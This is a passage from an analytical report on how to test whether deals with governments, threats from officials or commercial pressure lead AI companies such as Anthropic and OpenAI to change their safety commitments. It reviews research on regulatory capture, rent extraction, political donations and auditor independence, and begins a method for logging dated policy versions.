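# Do Deals with Governments Change AI Companies' Safety Commitments? How to Test It

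## What AI companies and governments can offer each other

Governments buy and test the most capable AI models, decide whether they can be exported, and write rules for the AI industry. The companies that build these models publish safety commitments, such as which tests they will run before a release and which uses they will refuse. Changes to these commitments often come shortly before or after a deal or dispute with officials, and outsiders then have to judge whether the two are connected.

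Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, won a contract worth up to $200 million from the US Department of Defense in July 2025. In February 2026 it published a new version of its main safety policy that dropped its 2023 promise to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. Other facts from that month suggest that it did not change the policy to suit a military customer. Anthropic was refusing to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). The company also closed a $30 billion funding round that valued it at $380 billion, up from about $4 billion when it made the promise. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments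 no longer made sense while competitors were racing ahead. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a Tech Trenches blog post, compares the policy with the valuations but does not claim that the money caused the change, because outsiders cannot see how the company decided. For the same reason, they cannot tell whether the contract played a part.

### Terms

A safety commitment is a public statement by an AI developer that it will or will not do something to limit harm, and it must be specific enough for an outsider to check. Anthropic's promise to pause was a safety commitment. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) quotes a statement to investors in the company's share prospectus that the market will reward reliable AI. That statement is not a safety commitment, because nothing Anthropic does could break it.

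A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained the pause promise, is an example. Companies also make commitments outside these frameworks, including stated limits, which are uses a company says it will not permit. The press often calls these red lines. OpenAI announced three when it agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* sets out the terms as the company described them.

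An accommodation is something a company does or gives up to gain a benefit from a government or business partner, or to avoid a penalty. OpenAI made one when it agreed to place its engineers with military users as part of that deal. In an undisclosed bargain, a company exchanges accommodations for benefits, or for relief from a threat, and the existence or terms of the exchange are not public. For example, a company might drop a stated limit in return for an official's private agreement to lift an export restriction.

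"Access" can mean a company's access to a government or a government's access to a company's models. A company has access when its chief executive can make a case to the president, or when it can bid for federal work. A government has access when, for example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, examines a model before its release. A single document can grant both kinds. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. All four company contracts in those pages provide for an exchange of models, data and expertise.

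### Four ways a policy can come to change

In a negotiated exchange, each side gives something and expects to end up better off than it would be without a deal. OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon is an example. OpenAI gained a place on the military's classified networks, and the Pentagon gained models and engineers. OpenAI says it also kept its three stated limits and full control over its safety software.

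Yielding to a threat is different, because refusal leaves the company worse off than if officials had never approached it. Economists call it rent extraction when officials win concessions by threatening costly rules or penalties. Whether officials are threatening a company or withholding a benefit depends on the starting point used for comparison. The Pentagon withdrew a benefit when it stopped buying from Anthropic, as any customer may, but it imposed a penalty that reached beyond the contract when it also labelled the company a supply-chain risk to national security. A federal district court ruled in August 2026 that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. A divided appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The penalty had not made Anthropic give way on the two disputed uses.

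A company may also act on a guess about what officials want, without being asked. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, reported that most technology chiefs had taken steps to win the new administration's favour, while Anthropic lobbied Congress against a bill to block state regulation of AI and angered White House staff. Rivals could have seen this and concluded that opposing the administration was risky. Such behaviour is hard to document because it requires no meeting, letter or contract clause. Vague rules probably encourage it. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) describes companies having to navigate personalities and politics because the administration publishes few standards.

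Finally, the change may have nothing to do with the government. Kaplan's explanation of the dropped pause promise is one example, and a decision based on a test result is another. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back a new model in late September 2026 after it did poorly in safety evaluations. If OpenAI had met with regulators the same week, the meeting and the decision would have looked connected.

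Saying that a government caused a change implies that the company would have acted differently without the deal or threat. Mixed cases are likely. A company may already be inclined to drop a commitment, and pressure from officials may affect only the date or the wording.

### What each side has to give

Contracts are the most visible thing a government can offer. The Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, paid for prototype AI tools for uses ranging from logistics to combat. They also entitled the companies to sensitive information, including test datasets, briefings on military missions and threats, and plans for future use of AI.

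Governments can also hold up a release or speed up a sale abroad. Axios says the administration runs a "shadow AI policy" company by company, outside formal rulemaking, through export controls, voluntary testing and purchasing rules. The administration can use the same powers to reward companies. Those it selects for its AI export programme get faster reviews of export licences, priority in federal credit programmes and diplomatic help in foreign markets.

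States and localities have much of the authority to grant the land, electricity and water that data centres need. Ohio gave data centres $2.5 billion in tax breaks from 2017 to 2024, and a 2015 Texas law gives the largest ones 20 years of tax relief, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*. Two Democratic candidates in Texas campaigned in 2026 on repealing that law, and one also wanted to let local communities reject projects. An investigator who looks only at federal officials can miss these state and local benefits.

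Governments can also give companies a say in the rules, though its value is harder to estimate. All four Pentagon contracts called for the companies' feedback on the department's strategy for adopting AI, and in June 2026 company heads discussed a global forum for AI standards with Trump at the G7 summit. Such influence invites accusations of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers public rules towards its own interests and away from the public's. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025 over its support for state regulation, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

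The main thing AI companies can offer governments is their models, which they can provide for testing before release or sell cheaply. In September 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, announced a usage-based discount with OpenAI that replaced a flat fee (Robles, 2026, *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*).

Companies can also relax the limits on how customers use a model. One Pentagon document called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning models that would seldom turn down a request. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation, and later said it was not the final version. OpenAI's spokesman said the department had proposed the wording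 and the company had rejected it. So by OpenAI's own account, officials asked for looser limits. We can't tell from the document whether the company conceded anything, because the final text remains unpublished.

Companies can offer politicians public support through endorsements, silence on a contested bill, or money. An owner's spending needs to be treated separately from the company's. For example, Elon Musk, who controls xAI's parent company, SpaceX, spent more than $276 million in support of one Republican Senate candidate in Texas, according to Engadget.

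Companies can also offer staff. OpenAI's amended contract allows its engineers to work in combatant commands, and all four 2025 contracts provide for briefings and simulated crises with company experts. Companies tend to supply computing power along with the model. OpenAI supplies the Pentagon only through the cloud, and in March 2026 it signed a deal to sell AI to defence and civilian agencies through Amazon's cloud unit, as CNA's *OpenAI to sell AI to US agencies through Amazon cloud unit* reports.

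### Accommodations that strengthen safety

An accommodation, as defined here, need not be bad for safety. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models under new export controls. The Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic restored them in early July after reworking their safeguards, and that the company said it had agreed to work more closely with the US government on testing before release. Government pressure made the models safer if the new safeguards work better than the old ones, but not if they mainly satisfied officials.

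The Pentagon contracts raise a similar difficulty. They require the companies to forecast the risks of future models, which could give the government early warning. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that such forecasts have had little evidence behind them and have favoured risks that make the industry look good. She would prefer independent assessors. A single deal can also lead to stricter testing of a model's public version while letting the military's version refuse fewer requests. An investigator therefore has to establish separately whether a deal changed a commitment and whether that change made harm more or less likely.

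### How much is at stake

Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to the prospectus for its 2026 share sale, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. On 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, that comes to less than $46 million.

A government's power over model releases can cost a company far more than government contracts bring in. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers in June 2026. Suppose, for illustration, that two such models earned a fifth of its sales and that their users did not move to older ones. About 18 days without them would then cost Anthropic one per cent of its annual revenue, as much as a full year of government contracts brings in. A company with little federal business may therefore still care a great deal what officials think of it. Anthropic's prospectus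 also warns that the dispute with the Pentagon could lead commercial customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

Public records show that the government has committed very little money to OpenAI. Poulson found in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that the Pentagon had committed about $2 million under the contract that the press values at $200 million, less than the $3.5 million in a little-noticed training contract with Cyber Command. The $200 million is the most the government may spend under the contract. These figures date from early in OpenAI's classified work and leave out anything that does not reach the public database. A contract can also help a company indirectly, because corporate clients often take sensitive government work as a sign that a supplier is reliable.

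The US government supplies about a fifth of SpaceX's revenue, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk's interplanetary manifesto*. Hindustan Times' *The Secrets Revealed in SpaceX's IPO Filing* lists NASA, the Pentagon and intelligence agencies among the customers. The figure covers the whole company, including rockets and satellites, so it doesn't show how much xAI earns from the government. Still, an official who wanted something from xAI could threaten SpaceX's government business, which is much larger than its AI contracts.

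### Commercial pressure

The main competing explanation for any change in a safety policy is commercial pressure. An AI company faces it constantly from investors, suppliers and rivals, and the sums involved are much larger than its government contracts. The table lists Anthropic's largest commitments to buy computing power and equipment, from its October 2026 filing as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

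| Partner | Anthropic's commitment | Other ties |
|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $114.5 billion through 2033 | has invested about $23 billion; sells Claude; builds rival models |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion through 2036 | has invested about $18 billion; sells Claude; builds rival models |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | investor; sells Claude; builds rival models |
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion in equipment leases | supplier |
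| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | builds rival models |

Anthropic owes the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, an earlier draft of the prospectus put the total at $518 billion, about 80% of which was impossible to cancel or payable regardless of use. Keeping a promise to pause becomes very expensive when bills of that size are fixed years ahead.

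Anthropic also sells through the same three cloud companies, and those sales made up 48% of its $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026. Two customers accounted for nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue, and neither had a long-term contract. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that relying on so few partners could create conflicts of interest and harm its access to computing power, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

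Competition between AI companies sets the pace of development. Anthropic tells investors that new models drive its revenue and that staying at the frontier involves releasing them continuously. Safety work competes for money with computing power and salaries. In one sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in September calling for slower development, and the company released a new version of its Opus model ten days later. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a sign that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does.

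Investors' influence is less straightforward. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race in which capability could outpace safety. They cannot simply vote down its policies, because a single share held for the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and Google and Amazon hold non-voting stock. Some investors may want more caution. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that misbehaving models cast doubt on whether the business can grow.

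A company can also face commercial and government pressure at the same time. In 2026, Amazon raised concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Axios reported. Amazon was then Anthropic's investor, supplier, distributor and competitor, so an accommodation by Anthropic afterward could have been a response to any of those interests as well as the government's.

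## How access and favours influence decisions, and how this has been measured

Researchers have studied dealings between companies and officials for more than fifty years, mostly in older industries such as railways, banking and energy. They disagree about which side usually prevails. Each theory predicts different evidence, so an investigator looking at an AI company needs to know several. The researchers' experiments matter too, because what plausibly looks like influence often turns out to have another explanation.

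### Industries that shape their own rules

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire the regulation they live under, and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He treated regulation as something politicians supply and companies buy with votes and campaign funds. A government can subsidise an industry, keep newcomers out, hold back substitute products or fix prices. A few companies with a lot at stake can organise easily, while the millions of customers who bear the cost each lose too little to fight it.

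Stigler's theory predicts that established companies will ask for rules that cost newcomers more than they cost the companies themselves, and that the companies' market shares will then hold or grow. He found that American states' limits on truck weights in the 1930s tended to be stricter where trucks competed more directly with railways. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI and expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them.

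Ernesto Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006), a review of the research, distinguishes two meanings of "capture". In the narrow sense, a regulated monopoly manipulates the agency that oversees it. In the broad sense, special interests influence any kind of state action. The review also shows why officials' moves into industry are hard to interpret. An official who hopes for a job in industry may go easy on future employers, or may regulate them strictly to show off valuable expertise. A former official on an AI company's payroll is therefore weak evidence of capture by itself. An investigator would learn more from the decisions that person made in government.

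Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a higher standard of proof in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). An investigator must first say what the public interest required in that case, then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. The investigator must also show that the industry intended the shift and did something that could plausibly have caused it. Suppose an AI company sends an agency its own wording for a testing rule, and the agency adopts it in place of a stricter draft. The two texts would show that the company acted and that the rule shifted, but not that the stricter draft was better for the public, since that draft may have been unworkable.

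Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation at all, from weak capture, where the rules still do some good but less than they should. They count pressure for looser rules as a form of capture, which Stigler's original account largely left out.

Information can have the same effect as money. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses the term "information capture" for cases in which companies send regulators so much technical material that nobody else can keep up. Agency staff cannot ignore this material, because a court may overturn a rule if the agency overlooked a serious objection. The record would contain long, dense submissions from industry and few replies from anyone else, but perhaps no donations or private meetings.

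Cultural capture can happen even when officials gain nothing personally. James Kwak, who developed the idea in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, describes officials who come to share an industry's outlook, vocabulary and assumptions because they identify with its people, admire them or know them socially. But an official persuaded by a good argument would behave in much the same way. One way to tell the two apart is to test whether officials give the same argument less weight when it comes from someone of lower status.

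### Pressure from officials on companies

Fred McChesney's *Rent Extraction and Rent Creation in the Economic Theory of Regulation* (1987) reverses Stigler's account. In this account, a politician proposes a rule that would be expensive for a company, the company offers a concession worth less than the rule would cost, and the politician drops the proposal. If the rule would have cost $100 million and the concession is worth $60 million, the company is $40 million better off than if it had refused, but $60 million worse off than before the threat.

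Officials may threaten a company, win a concession and then quietly back down, leaving the law unchanged. An investigator who studies only new rules would miss this exchange, and one who sees that the outcome favoured the company could mistake it for successful lobbying. The evidence to look for is the full sequence of threat, concession and retreat. Officials also have reason to offer relief that expires or needs renewal, because they can't threaten to let a permanent exemption lapse.

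Knowing who acted first helps to distinguish McChesney's account from Stigler's. If a company drafts a voluntary testing agreement and takes it to officials, it is probably seeking an advantage, as Stigler describes. If the agreement appears a week after officials mention export controls, the company may be trying to avoid those controls, as McChesney describes. The order of events is not conclusive on its own, because a company may expect a threat and act before officials make it.

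### Whether donations open doors

Donors tend to get meetings with politicians. Politicians may be rewarding donations, or people may give to politicians who would have met them anyway. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) separated these explanations with an experiment in the summer of 2013. CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, asked 191 members of the House of Representatives to meet local people about a bill to ban a chemical. All 191 belonged to one party, and none had yet cosponsored the bill.

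Everyone due to attend had donated to political campaigns. The researchers put offices with similar members into groups of three and picked one office in each group at random. That office received an email describing the visitors as donors. The other two received the same email, except that it described the visitors as constituents.

| Who agreed to meet the group | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
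|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The member or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone in the office | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The donor label clearly affected the seniority of the person who turned up, but its effect on whether anyone turned up was small enough to be chance. Of 64 offices, 8 offered donors a member or chief of staff, compared with 3 of 127 for constituents. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, but its true size is uncertain because the counts are small.

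Because chance decided which offices learned about the donations, shared politics cannot explain the result. Staff may have wanted to repay past gifts, but the emails never claimed that the visitors had given to that particular member. Staff may also have hoped for future donations, or taken the word "donors" as a sign that the group cared more about the bill. The result concerns access to meetings. Only nine members cosponsored the bill during the study, at the same rate in both groups, and Kalla and Broockman say this reveals little about effects on legislation.

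The experiment applies only partly to AI companies, because officials already know that the companies' chief executives are wealthy, and because executive agencies make most of the decisions at issue here. It suggests that money can plausibly get AI companies access to more senior officials, but it doesn't show what those officials then do.

Donors do not always get better treatment. For *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent freedom-of-information requests to local governments in five American states and found no evidence that donors fared better. One possible reason is that the law obliges officials to answer records requests but not to grant meetings. If so, investigators should concentrate on benefits that officials are free to refuse.

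### What a White House meeting is worth

In *All the President's Friends*, Brown and Huang searched White House visitor logs from 2009 to 2015 for senior executives of companies in the S&P 1500 share index. They found 2,401 meetings with federal officials. About 11% of the companies had such a meeting in a given year, and these were large companies that made up about 40% of the total market value. Companies that had given more to Barack Obama's campaigns were more likely to get a meeting.

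From the day before a meeting to ten days after it, the companies' shares rose 0.38% more than general market movements would predict. The gain was 0.51% for companies that had given more to Obama than to his opponent, and 0.27% for the rest. The companies that had visited later won more government contracts than similar companies, and there were signs that regulators treated them more favourably.

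Executives may get invitations when their companies are already doing well. To address this, Brown and Huang studied Donald Trump's election in 2016, which cut many companies off from their White House contacts all at once. Over the next three days, shares in companies with access to Obama's officials did about 0.70% worse than those of similar companies. News about individual companies is unlikely to explain a drop that hit them all on the same date. But investors may also have expected Trump's policies to hurt the kinds of business that had been close to Obama, and controls for donations, lobbying and contracts may not fully account for this.

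Share prices can show that investors expected a benefit, but not what the company gave up for it, or whether that included a safety commitment. The method also needs listed shares, which Anthropic did not have before its 2026 offering. Google and Microsoft have had them for decades, but they are so large that a single decision about an AI model would barely move their share prices.

### Tariff exemptions and case-by-case favours

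Officials decide one company at a time whether to grant an export licence or permit the release of a model. The nearest well-studied parallel is probably the tariff exemptions of Trump's first term. From 2018 his administration taxed most imports from China and let companies apply to have particular products exempted. The Office of the US Trade Representative ruled on the applications, with little outside supervision.

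*The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examined 7,015 applications for tariff exemptions, of which 14.6% were approved. It compared the outcomes with each company's political spending in the 2016 election cycle. That was about two years before the tariffs, so few companies could have spent the money to win exemptions.

Companies that had given more to Republicans were more likely to have their applications approved. An increase in these donations of one standard deviation, a common yardstick for a sizeable difference between companies, was associated with a rise of 3.94 percentage points in the chance of approval. That would raise the chance for an average application from 14.6% to about 18.5%. The same increase in donations to Democrats was associated with a fall of 3.40 points, which would lower the chance to about 11.2%. Judging by share prices,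 approval was worth roughly $51 million to the median company. Applications that met the office's published criteria were also more likely to be approved.

Donating to the president's inauguration made no detectable difference, but hiring lobbyists with ties to the administration did. Investigators should therefore be cautious about treating a single well-publicised gift as strong evidence of influence.

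Eldes, Lee and Osgood (2025), in *Trade lobbying works (for big firms)*, studied the same programme and read it more charitably. They estimate that lobbying on the tariffs raised a company's chance of an exemption by 10% to 16%. In their view, lobbying mainly showed officials which companies the tariffs would really hurt. Officials wanted to limit the economic damage without granting many exemptions, so they favoured large employers. Owning a subsidiary in China counted heavily against a company of any size. Companies also directed most of their lobbying at Congress, which would be an indirect way to make a deal with the president.

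The charitable explanation does not easily account for the donations to Democrats, because giving to the opposition in 2016 did not make a company need an exemption any less in 2018. It fits the lobbying results better. When Fotak and colleagues allowed for differences between states, the effect of lobbying was no longer statistically significant, while the effects of donations remained. Officials may have treated lobbying as a sign of need and donations as a sign of loyalty.

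Fotak and colleagues ran the same test on a separate scheme for steel and aluminium tariffs, where an inspector general oversaw the process and the public could comment on applications. They found no relation between political spending and approval among 14,671 requests, and they credit the oversight. The oversight may well have helped, but the Commerce Department also approved almost 89% of those requests, which left far fewer refusals that could have served as punishment. The result also doesn't rule out individual favours. In 2019, the inspector general issued an alert about communications that suggested improper influence in the scheme.

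This evidence makes it credible that a US administration would reward friends and punish opponents when deciding cases one by one, but it does not show that one did so in any particular case. The studies found a bias across thousands of similar applications, whereas there are only a handful of frontier AI companies. The companies in the studies also received favours for their political spending, while AI companies are suspected of changing their safety policies in exchange for favours. The tariff research provides no evidence about that kind of exchange.

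### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Two studies of auditors and rating agencies bear more directly on safety, because they test whether assessors go easy on companies that pay them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who checked their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) randomly chose half of 473 plants, assigned auditors to them at random and paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other teams repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports.

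Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

Random assignment rules out the explanation that cleaner plants chose more honest auditors. But the plants got independent assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so the study can't show which mattered most. An AI company's outside evaluators are often in the same position as Gujarat's old auditors, since the company selects them and decides what they can see. The comparison is weaker for measurement, because a second team can check a pollution reading by putting a probe in the same chimney, while AI evaluators may reasonably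 disagree about which test measures a danger.

Bond ratings are a case where only the payer changed. Rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors paid for these grades until the 1970s, when Moody's (in 1970) and Standard & Poor's (in 1974) started charging the borrowers instead. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' grades for the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower grades than Moody's while investors still paid it, but its grades rose to match Moody's after it started charging borrowers.

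The economy cannot explain this, because both agencies were grading the same bonds at the same time. The rise was also concentrated among weaker borrowers and those likely to pay higher fees, where the temptation to give higher grades was greatest. Some other change inside Standard & Poor's in 1974 could explain the rise, but it would have to have affected just those bonds.

Neither study involved a secret agreement. An assessor who wants to be hired again has enough reason to be lenient without being asked. The same could be true of the external auditors that AI companies agreed to hire and pay under the September 2026 White House accord. A government unit could also be lenient towards a company if it depends on that company's goodwill for early access to its models. Finding no incriminating email therefore doesn't rule out influence.

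### What researchers have found in AI policy

Research on AI companies' influence began with interviews of people who had observed it. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, with specialists from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed each specialist a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

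| Channel | What companies do | Interviews naming it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | lobby, hold private meetings, host events | 13 |
| Academic capture | fund researchers or give them computing power | 10 |
| Information management | withhold facts or release favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | benefit from officials' respect for engineers and executives | 7 |
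| Media capture | influence news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | give money, or honours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Information overload | send more material than officials can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | delay or disrupt official work | 1 |

The counts show what informed people noticed in early 2024, so a channel that works well in private would score low. They do not measure how much each channel changed policy. Most of the specialists did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Their main worry was weak regulation or none, and only three discussed the use of rules against competitors.

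Several interviewees regarded voluntary safety policies, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as a way to set the terms of later regulation. If they are right, a company may write a commitment partly for officials to read, and governments could influence its content before any deal. Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation of this kind can often be beneficial.

In 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. One interviewee said many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. An announcement like this can therefore affect behaviour before anyone donates.

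The study covers only the channels through which companies influence policymakers. Its interviews took place before the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and before export controls forced the company to suspend two models. A list for use in 2026 would also need to include threats by officials against companies.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested for information capture, in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence. They used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, then compared comments of equal length. Civil society groups and universities cited more than twice as many sources as businesses, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the businesses' rate. Tran and colleagues conclude that public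 comments alone offer little evidence of information capture.

That is a useful check on a popular claim, but it tests only part of Wagner's theory. She was concerned with volume, and comparing comments of equal length removes differences in length, which are one source of it. Businesses also submitted more comments than any other group, with 709. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal and government sources far more than their members did. Counting sources also does not show whether officials changed anything. Tran and colleagues cite research by Love on 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

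Companies may have little need to win the argument in public comments if they can make their case to officials in private. The best available figures on lobbying are from 2023, when industry employed 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington, according to research that Wei and colleagues cite. That year, 77% of registered meetings about AI with senior members of the European Commission were with industry.

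More recent authors use the word "capture" more readily than the specialists of 2024 did. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, describe AI companies' control over regulation and public narratives as a significant threat to the rule of law. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that the people who come to lead AI companies tend to believe in the benefits of advanced AI and stand to gain personally from building it, so they are likely to resist restraint. It also cites a report that one AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics. These are reasons to expect pressure for weak rules, but proving capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard would still require connecting a company's action to a particular decision and showing that the decision harmed the public.

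### Whether calls for regulation are themselves capture

When David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025, he was warning of the opposite danger, that rules would be too strict for everyone else. His accusation closely follows Stigler's argument. Safety rules require test teams, auditors and paperwork, which cost roughly the same whatever a company's size. The leading companies already have most of these, so a law requiring what they already do would cost them little and their smaller rivals a great deal. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has also described the leading companies' safety campaign as an attempt to lock out competitors.

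Some features of AI make the argument stronger. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes how rules often apply above a fixed technical threshold. As the technology improves, a threshold meant for today's leaders comes to cover smaller companies that may be unable to comply. Ball also notes that developers who publish their models for anyone to download often cannot monitor how people use them, so a rule that requires monitoring could shut them out whatever their budget.

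Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a public statement that month. He said that start-ups were among the company's most important customers and that it had no interest in harming them. He also pointed to the California safety law that Anthropic had supported, which he said exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

The exemption weakens much of the charge. Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year. Anthropic, with 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, would spend about 0.2% of its revenue. A start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 20%, but the exemption means it pays nothing. A company whose revenue has just passed $500 million would spend 2%, about nine times Anthropic's share. So the law could burden a mid-sized rival more than Anthropic, relative to its revenue, while exempting start-ups.

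Critics of the regulatory capture argument also doubt that AI companies need regulation to keep rivals out. One specialist told Wei and colleagues that the idea "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", because the cost of training already keeps rivals out. Another argued that AI companies were not yet seeking such protection because they were not yet making money from their products. That reason is less convincing now that Anthropic sells so much.

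An industry can also make accusations of capture to fight off regulation, a tactic that a LessWrong post describes as *reverse regulatory capture*. People who already distrust large companies are the most likely to be persuaded. An investigator should therefore examine the accusers' interests as closely as those of the accused.

The details of a company's proposals would be better evidence. A company that wants to burden rivals would probably propose only rules it already meets, whereas one worried about safety would probably also propose some that go against its own interests, such as letting outside evaluators publish findings it would rather keep quiet. Another good test is whether the company offers to exempt small developers whose models pose little risk, because that exemption would remove much of the competitive benefit while keeping most of the protection.

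Private lobbying is probably more revealing than public statements. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A company's suggested amendments, and the positions of trade associations it funds, would show whether it fought for the strict parts of a bill or tried to remove them. Even if a company strongly supported a strict bill in private, researchers would still need to check whom the bill would hurt most.

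Other evidence, such as Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, fits both readings. A company might drop such a promise and then ask for rules that bind everyone because it cared about safety but could not realistically pause alone, or because it wanted its rivals to slow down.

Good and selfish motives can coexist. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers because the laws were good for business. If a leaked memo showed that an AI company hoped a testing law would ruin a competitor, that would be strong evidence of intent. But the law might still prevent more harm than it caused, in which case it would not be capture as Carpenter and Moss define it.

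## Listing a company's safety commitments and dating every change

Before asking why a company changed a safety commitment, an investigator has to establish exactly what the company promised and when that changed. AI companies spread their promises across policies, product launches, essays and financial filings, and they often describe their revisions as minor.

### Collecting the documents

The collection should start with every dated version of the company's frontier safety framework, its usage policy (the rules for customers), the document that describes how its models should behave, and any pledges it has signed. A company may have more than one framework. Besides its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to meet its legal obligations, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research group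 GovAI. The critic Nathan Calvin considers this second framework weaker and says it contains nothing binding on models used only inside the company, as thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

Investigators should save a copy of each file, because the text at a link may change. For example, two separate files of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) are both labelled "Version 2.1" and have the effective date 31 March 2025. Anthropic may have only fixed a typo between them, but investigators would need to compare the files to find out.

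The log should record each version's publication and effective dates, the company's stated reason for the change, who approved it and how much notice the company gave. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026, the day the company announced it, so outsiders had no notice. Anthropic's rules allow this because they require publication only on or before the effective date. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors.

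After its update of 26 May 2026, Anthropic's policy page linked to marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. It had none for version 3.0, the largest rewrite, so readers had to make their own.

### Splitting a policy into promises

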